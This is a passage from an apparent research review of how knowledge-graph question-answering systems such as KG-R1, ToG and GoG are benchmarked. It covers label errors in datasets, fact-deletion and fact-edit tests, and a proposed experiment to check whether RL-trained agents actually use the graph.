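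Temp-R1's results on unfamiliar data show a similar but milder pattern. It scores 70.5 on questions from one of its training datasets and 64.2 on TimelineKGQA-ICEWS-Actor, which it did not train on. PoK scores 60.2 on that dataset overall, but does better than Temp-R1 on medium-difficulty questions (45.6 against 38.8). The dataset may not be entirely new to Temp-R1, which also trained on MULTITQ, a dataset that draws on the same ICEWS records of political events.

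### What the scores can hide

Scores for the same model or method can differ widely between papers. Without a graph, Qwen2.5-7B gets 21.37 on WebQSP in the KG-R1 comparison and 46.97 in Wang and Yu's. ToG gets 65.00 on WebQSP with Qwen2.5-7B in the KG-R1 comparison, but only 6.14 with Qwen3-8B in Chang and colleagues' comparison. This may come partly from how well each model follows ToG's prompts and partly from how strictly each team marks the answers. These differences are larger than most of the gains from training, so it makes sense to compare scores only within one paper.

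The small size of the searched graph is one reason for caution about the accuracy gains. KG-R1 uses Freebase data with 4.9 million entities and 663 relations, a small fraction of the full graph, and for each question the agent searches only the part prepared around that question. An agent searching aimlessly is more likely to find the answer by chance in such a small area. Running the trained agent on all of Freebase would show how much its accuracy depends on this preparation.

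Accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In one of KG-R1's examples, from GrailQA, the agent is asked for the video games published by Softdisk and lists twelve names. Seven are among the twelve labelled games, and the other five include a film company and a school. Precision and recall are both 7/12, so F1 is 0.58. The answer is fully correct if any match counts, but wrong if only the first name counts, because the list begins with a person, Augusto Cury. The list is in alphabetical order, so its first entry doesn't represent the agent's best guess. In an example from T-REx, the first of the agent's six answers is also wrong and two later ones are right. KG-R1 defines Hits@1 loosely enough that either list might count as a success.

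Strict matching has the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, give the example of a WebQSP question about what the Australian dollar is called. The label is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. The choice of matching method may affect comparisons less than absolute scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, found that matching answers by meaning changed the scores but mostly preserved the pattern of which missing facts hurt a system's performance most.

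A larger problem is that many of the labels appear to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues inspected more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 datasets by hand, and on average judged only 57% to be correct. These are the figures for five of the sets:

| Dataset | Questions inspected | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% |
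| FreeBaseQA | 60 | 98.7% |

The samples are small, so the margin of error is about ten points either way for WebQSP and about six for CWQ. The reporting also contains slips, since 98.7% is not a possible share of 60 questions and the text gives 25% for MetaQA instead of 20%. Even with generous allowances for these problems, a great many of the labels are bad.

Some WebQSP answers are wrong. Its answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. Others are out of date, such as Ollanta Humala as president of Peru. Some questions are ambiguous ("What does George Wilson do for a living?") or have no factual answer ("What to do today in Atlanta with kids?"). Counting all of these as errors is a much stricter standard than the one behind the high accuracy that Yih and colleagues reported for their labels.

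If the audit is roughly right, KG-R1's score on WebQSP looks rather strange. An agent that scores 82.75 when only 52% of the labels are good must agree with a bad label on at least 31% of all questions. Allowing for the margin of error, the minimum is still about 21%. This is not always a fault in the agent. An agent that reads the 2015 version of Freebase faithfully will name Humala, and it rightly gets credit for following the graph. But to give "2005" as a place, an agent has to choose a relation that doesn't fit the question, which it can learn to do only by picking up the annotators' habits. Training on thousands of questions with the same kinds of mistakes would encourage this, and a prompted system would not get the benefit.

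Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions about Wikidata. They started from an important topic, such as the Nobel Prize, and sampled about 15 neighbouring entities. A language model then selected where to expand this small graph until it contained enough information for a multi-step question. The model wrote the question, its answer and a SPARQL query, and a program ran the query to check that it returned the same answer. The researchers inspected 300 of the results and judged 96% correct. GPT-4.1 and recent graph systems, including PoG, achieved only moderate scores on these questions, which suggests that scores on the older sets overstate how well such systems perform.

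Even a benchmark with correct labels is a poor test of graph use if a model can answer its questions without the graph. FreeBaseQA has the cleanest labels in the audit, but GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions from memory. WebQSP has a similar weakness. In Wang and Yu's tests, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.43 on WebQSP without a graph and 81.34 with one, a gain of only 3.9 points. The graph raised the same model's score on CWQ from 31.92 to 52.38, so CWQ is the better test of whether a system uses its graph. Even on CWQ, KG-R1 gave at least a fifth of its correct answers without having retrieved them.

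## Tests that remove or change graph facts

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on the graph by changing the graph and asking the same question again. Logs and the scores computed from them, such as the Knowledge Grounded Rate, show only where an answer seems to have come from.

Four models all answer "Portuguese" when asked the nationality of Ana's brother Rui. The table shows how each would respond to three changes, made one at a time.

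| What the model does | Delete Rui's nationality | Make Rui Brazilian | Make Ana Brazilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the path through Rui and uses only the graph | No answer | Brazilian | Portuguese |
| Follows the same path, but uses memory if it finds nothing | Portuguese | Brazilian | Portuguese |
| Looks up Ana's own nationality | Portuguese | Portuguese | Brazilian |
| Answers from memory | Portuguese | Portuguese | Portuguese |

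After the deletion, three of the four models still answer "Portuguese", so this answer shows only that the model used memory or another path. That path might be sensible, such as inferring Rui's nationality from his birthplace. Changing Rui's nationality to Brazilian is more informative, because a model that relies on it should now answer "Brazilian". Changing Ana's nationality to Brazilian then distinguishes the shortcut from memory.

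If editing a fact changes the model's answer, the model depends on that fact, but it may not be reasoning soundly with it. A model that retrieved the nationalities of Ana and her brother Rui and picked one at random would give Rui's edited nationality half the time, without distinguishing between the two people. Similarly, a fall in accuracy after a fact is deleted shows that the model depends on the fact, but not that it reasons soundly with it.

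A model can also fail to follow an edit for more than one reason. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses two-hop questions in which the prompt changes one fact and the model has to remember the other, so the model might accept the changed fact but fail to combine the two. *FIDES* (2026) keeps the retrieved passage the same except for the part that contains the answer, which it rewrites, so a wrong answer can't be due to a poor search. The test is hard because it uses questions on which the model has a strong memory. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) similarly compares a model's answers on original and altered versions of a database.

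An agent does its own searching, so editing its graph tests both whether the agent finds a fact and whether it uses it. The server's log can separate the two. If the log shows that the server returned "Brazilian" and the agent answered "Portuguese", the agent found the fact but didn't use it.

### Which missing facts do the most damage

In MissDiag, Wang and colleagues delete triples from the small graph that comes with each question in KGQAGen-10k. If the graph has n triples and the severity is α, they remove about αn of them, but at least one, and they always leave at least one. At a severity of 0.3, a graph of ten triples loses three. They choose the triples in four ways:

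- random removal, from the whole graph
- source-context removal, from triples that touch an entity in the question but don't touch an answer
- relation-level removal, which starts with the most common relation in the graph
- answer-adjacent removal, from triples that touch an answer or are one hop away, nearest first

The question and the labelled answers stay the same. For each question, the paired degradation is

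δ = F1 with the complete graph − F1 with the reduced graph,

and a system's score is the average of δ over all questions. A positive number is a loss. Because each question is compared with itself, a system can't look robust just because one condition happened to have easier questions.

The main comparison covers 1,050 questions on which all four kinds of removal were possible. The table gives losses in F1 points at a severity of 0.3. ReaRev, NuTrea and NSM are neural networks trained to pick answers out of a graph. MindMap, StructGPT and KG-GPT put graph facts into a language model's prompt, and ToG, PoG and GoG (Generate-on-Graph) are prompted agents. These six systems all use Qwen2.5-7B. The last four systems in the table are ordinary language models that receive the graph as text.

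| System | F1, complete graph | Answer-adjacent | Random | Relation-level | Source-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev | 80.8 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| NuTrea | 77.2 | 12.2 | 1.9 | −2.7 | −9.9 |
| NSM | 46.7 | 12.1 | 3.0 | −5.2 | −24.1 |
| MindMap | 46.2 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| StructGPT | 52.9 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 8.0 | −0.7 |
| KG-GPT | 45.7 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| ToG | 79.5 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
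| PoG | 79.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| GoG | 81.7 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 21.3 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4 | 15.8 | 6.1 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Removing facts near the answer lowers every system's score the most, by an average of 14.1 points, compared with 7.0 for random removal. Removing facts near the question's entities lowers scores by at most 4.2 points and often raises them. NSM's score rises from 46.7 to 70.8, presumably because it has fewer irrelevant facts to choose from.

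This is odd if the systems follow paths, because deleting the triple that links Ana to Rui breaks the path just as deleting Rui's nationality does. If the first deletion does little harm, a system may be looking for any triple whose relation fits the question, without checking that it connects to Ana. That shortcut would be risky in a large graph with thousands of nationality triples.

However, much of the difference could come from how the two removals are designed. Source-context removal never deletes a triple that contains an answer, so it can't remove the one fact a one-hop question needs. On longer paths, it may delete an irrelevant fact about Ana and leave her link to Rui in place. It can also run out of triples to delete, which may be why its effect hardly changed when Wang and colleagues varied the severity from 0.1 to 0.5.

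Answer-adjacent removal, on the other hand, can take the answer's name out of the prompt, because the language models see only the triples that remain. A model that was only copying a plausible name would then fail too. Some of the loss also comes from how F1 is calculated. If a question has four answers with one triple each, and three of those triples are removed, a system that reports exactly what is left gets an F1 of 0.4. The four ordinary language models lost an average of 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 on questions with one.

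MissDiag also can't show how much the models rely on memory, since it has no condition with an empty graph. Qwen2.5-7B still scores 64.0 after answer-adjacent removal, which could come from memory or from the remaining triples. The graphs are small enough to fit in a prompt, and the plain model given the graph this way outscores all three agents built on it. The results are therefore better evidence of how systems read facts than of how they search for them.

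### Removing a fact but keeping the answer derivable

Many experiments delete triples at random. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), for example, deletes important triples for WebQSP and CWQ questions with a set probability to produce graphs that are 20% or 40% incomplete. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, object that random deletion can leave a question with no answer in the graph, so a lower score may not measure reasoning. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, object that real gaps aren't random, and use real updates to a graph instead.

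The benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built, BRINK, removes a fact only if other facts point to it. A program first looks for rules such as

parent(X, Y) and child(Y, Z) ⇒ sibling(X, Z).

A rule's confidence is the share of cases matching its left side in which the graph also contains the right side. For each rule that passes the thresholds, they delete up to 30 facts that match its right side and keep the facts that match its left side. GPT-4 then writes a question about each deleted fact. They do this for a synthetic graph of family relations, FB15k-237 (a small part of Freebase), and a Wikidata graph with 20 million triples. They also replace the entities' names with random numbers so that a model can't answer the questions from memory.

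In a check that gave language models the remaining path and the rule for each question, GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the deleted answers and GPT-3.5-turbo found 84% to 88%. A system that finds the right evidence can therefore answer most of the questions.

Zhou and colleagues report the share of questions on which the system gives any correct answer, and the Hard Hits Rate, the share of those successes that include the answer whose triple they deleted. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions on which the system found that answer. These are the results for GoG, which was designed for incomplete graphs.

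| Graph | Any correct answer | Hard Hits Rate | Found the particular answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 60% | 96% | 58% | 48 |
| Family, incomplete | 58% | 28% | 16% | 36 |
| FB15k-237, complete | 46% | 57% | 26% | 26 |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 20% | 23% | 5% | 11 |

On the family graph, the first column barely changes because the system can still look up most of the other answers to a question, but it finds the deleted answer far less often. Zhou and colleagues explain that GoG fills gaps from the language model's memory, which doesn't help when people are identified by numbers such as 139 and 205.

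RoG and PoG lost less. Under looser scoring, RoG's F1 fell from 44.0 to 33.2 and PoG's from 30.2 to 18.6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that trained systems such as RoG handle missing facts better than prompted ones such as PoG. But they split the questions at random, and up to 30 questions can come from one rule, so RoG's training data probably covered many of the test rules. RoG may have learned those rules rather than a general way of finding alternative paths.

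In about 70% of failures, the system retrieved no path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it retrieved the evidence but still answered wrongly. When asked who Ian Holm's spouse was, one system retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage".

BRINK uses some unreliable rules, which matters for the question of spurious paths. The confidence threshold is only 0.3, although Zhou and colleagues call the rules high-confidence. The rules' real reliability is higher than their measured confidence, because some apparent errors will be true facts that the graph lacks. Under one rule, two men are brothers if one is a child's father and the other is the child's uncle, although the uncle could be the mother's brother. Under another, the path to the currency of *Annie Hall*'s budget goes from the film to the United States, then to New York, then to the currency of New York's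 economic statistics.

These are spurious paths, and a rule that siblings share a nationality would probably pass the threshold too. BRINK could then delete Ana's nationality, include a question about it, and count Rui's nationality as the proper evidence. A good score therefore shows that a system can make plausible inferences from the graph, but not that it avoids shortcuts. A system that refused to guess would score badly.

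When Zhou and colleagues put the real names back, scores rose considerably, while official Freebase codes did no better than random numbers. They take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on memory. Memory may explain part of the gain, but a name also indicates whether something is a country or a film, for example, which a number like "2896" does not. Keeping the names and editing the facts would separate the two explanations, because memory would then favour the wrong answer.

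In *GR-Agent*, the same researchers (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) built an agent for such graphs by giving GPT-4o-mini one tool that lists relation paths, another that follows them to entities, and a third that gives the answer. GR-Agent's performance drops less than that of the other prompted systems when facts are missing, and on FB15k-237 it does better overall than RoG. When the missing fact is the reverse of a symmetric one, such as a spouse relation, its Hard Hits Rate is 63.6%, compared with 50.0% for PoG. Only 27 of the 1,066 rules are of this type, so the comparison may be based on a dozen questions. The prompt also states that graphs are always incomplete and includes an instruction to combine indirect evidence, and this hint alone might account for some of the gain.

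### Influential facts can be unhelpful ones

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) explains individual answers by deleting parts of the graph path given to the model. A language model first extracts a medical graph from reference articles. For each multiple-choice question, the system finds the shortest path between entities in the question and turns it into text for the model. It then removes one entity, relation or triple at a time and checks whether the model picks a different option.

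In KGRAG-Ex, removing a whole triple had the greatest effect in 57 of 128 cases from one set of medical questions and 23 of 37 from another. This is expected, since it removes the most text. Changes near the start of the path altered the answer more often than changes elsewhere. This finding is not directly comparable with the MissDiag result, which appears to be the opposite, because both ends of a KGRAG-Ex path usually come from the question, so neither is the answer.

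Their main example shows why influence is a poor guide to reasoning. The question is what to call the condition of a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid, which in turn led to underdeveloped lungs. The model wrongly answers "an association" when given the full path, but correctly answers "a sequence" when the entity in the middle of the path, a form of high blood pressure in the lungs, is removed. The user reads in the explanation that this entity is the most important condition for answering the question, even though including it led the model to the wrong answer.

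The example also suggests that the model is unstable. Removing only the last relation changes the answer from "an association" to "a sequence", but removing the whole last triple, including that relation, leaves the answer unchanged. If such small edits can change an answer, some of the changes that Balanos and colleagues count may have little to do with the content of the fact. Rewording the path without changing its meaning would show how often this happens.

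### The missing test of agents trained by reinforcement learning

MissDiag, BRINK and KGRAG-Ex include none of the agents trained by reinforcement learning, and no one seems to have published a deletion or edit test of KG-R1, Graph-R1 or a similar agent. The transfer test in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* replaces both the whole graph and the questions, so no question is tested on two different graphs. Proof-of-Use changes what a tool returns, but its perturbation reward depends only on whether the agent still calls the result helpful.

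*Plan Then Retrieve* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent for incomplete graphs. When the graph lacks a fact, the agent searches the web, and if it runs out of steps, it answers from memory. These fallbacks are useful in practice, but because of them, a good score on an incomplete graph is little evidence of how much the agent depends on the graph.

*RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) hides the direct link for a fact during training, and its agent, a small network that walks through the graph, has to find other evidence for that fact. A language model then gives a reward of 1 if the evidence implies the fact, 0.5 if it is only relevant, and 0 otherwise. For example, a walk from the mathematician Ramanujan to a formula he is known for, and from there to G. H. Hardy, who studied it, reaches the right academic adviser without showing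 that Hardy advised him. *RANGER* reports better final answers with the language model's reward than with a reward for reaching the right entity. But it hides links to make the agent's task harder, and having a language model score the path can't replace changing a fact and checking whether the answer changes.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on KG-R1. Its graph sits on a separate server, so editing a fact requires no retraining. It also chooses its words deterministically in testing, so a different answer after an edit would not be due to random sampling. KGQAGen-10k would supply suitable questions, because each has a formal query that a program can run again to find the right answer after an edit. For perhaps 1,000 questions that the agent answers correctly, the experimenter would run it again under each of these conditions:

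- with the last fact on the reference path deleted
- with that fact changed to another plausible value, such as "Brazilian"
- with the first link changed, so that Ana's brother is now Pedro, who is Brazilian, while Rui and his nationality stay in the graph
- with the fact behind a likely shortcut changed, such as Ana's own nationality
- with an unrelated fact changed, to measure how often answers flip for no good reason
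- with an empty graph

The third condition would settle the question MissDiag leaves open, because it breaks the path without removing the old answer's name. Graphs often store a fact twice, for instance as "parent" and "child", so each edit has to cover both copies. The edited facts should include both obscure and well-known ones, because the model's memory interferes more with its use of the graph when a fact is well known. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each result would be about three percentage points.

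KG-R1's published scores suggest that, if the last fact is removed from the graph, the agent will still give most of the correct CWQ answers that it originally gave without retrieving them, because it never saw that fact.

Running the same test on the model before training would show what the training changed. The trained agent would keep the old answer after an edit more often than the untrained one if training mainly strengthened the model's recall, and would follow more of the edits if training taught it to use the graph. The comparison should use only questions that both versions answer correctly on the original graph, since the untrained model will probably answer only the easier ones correctly. Testing the version of KG-R1 trained without the retrieval reward as well would show whether that reward makes answers depend on what the agent retrieves, or only makes the right entity appear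 more often in the log.
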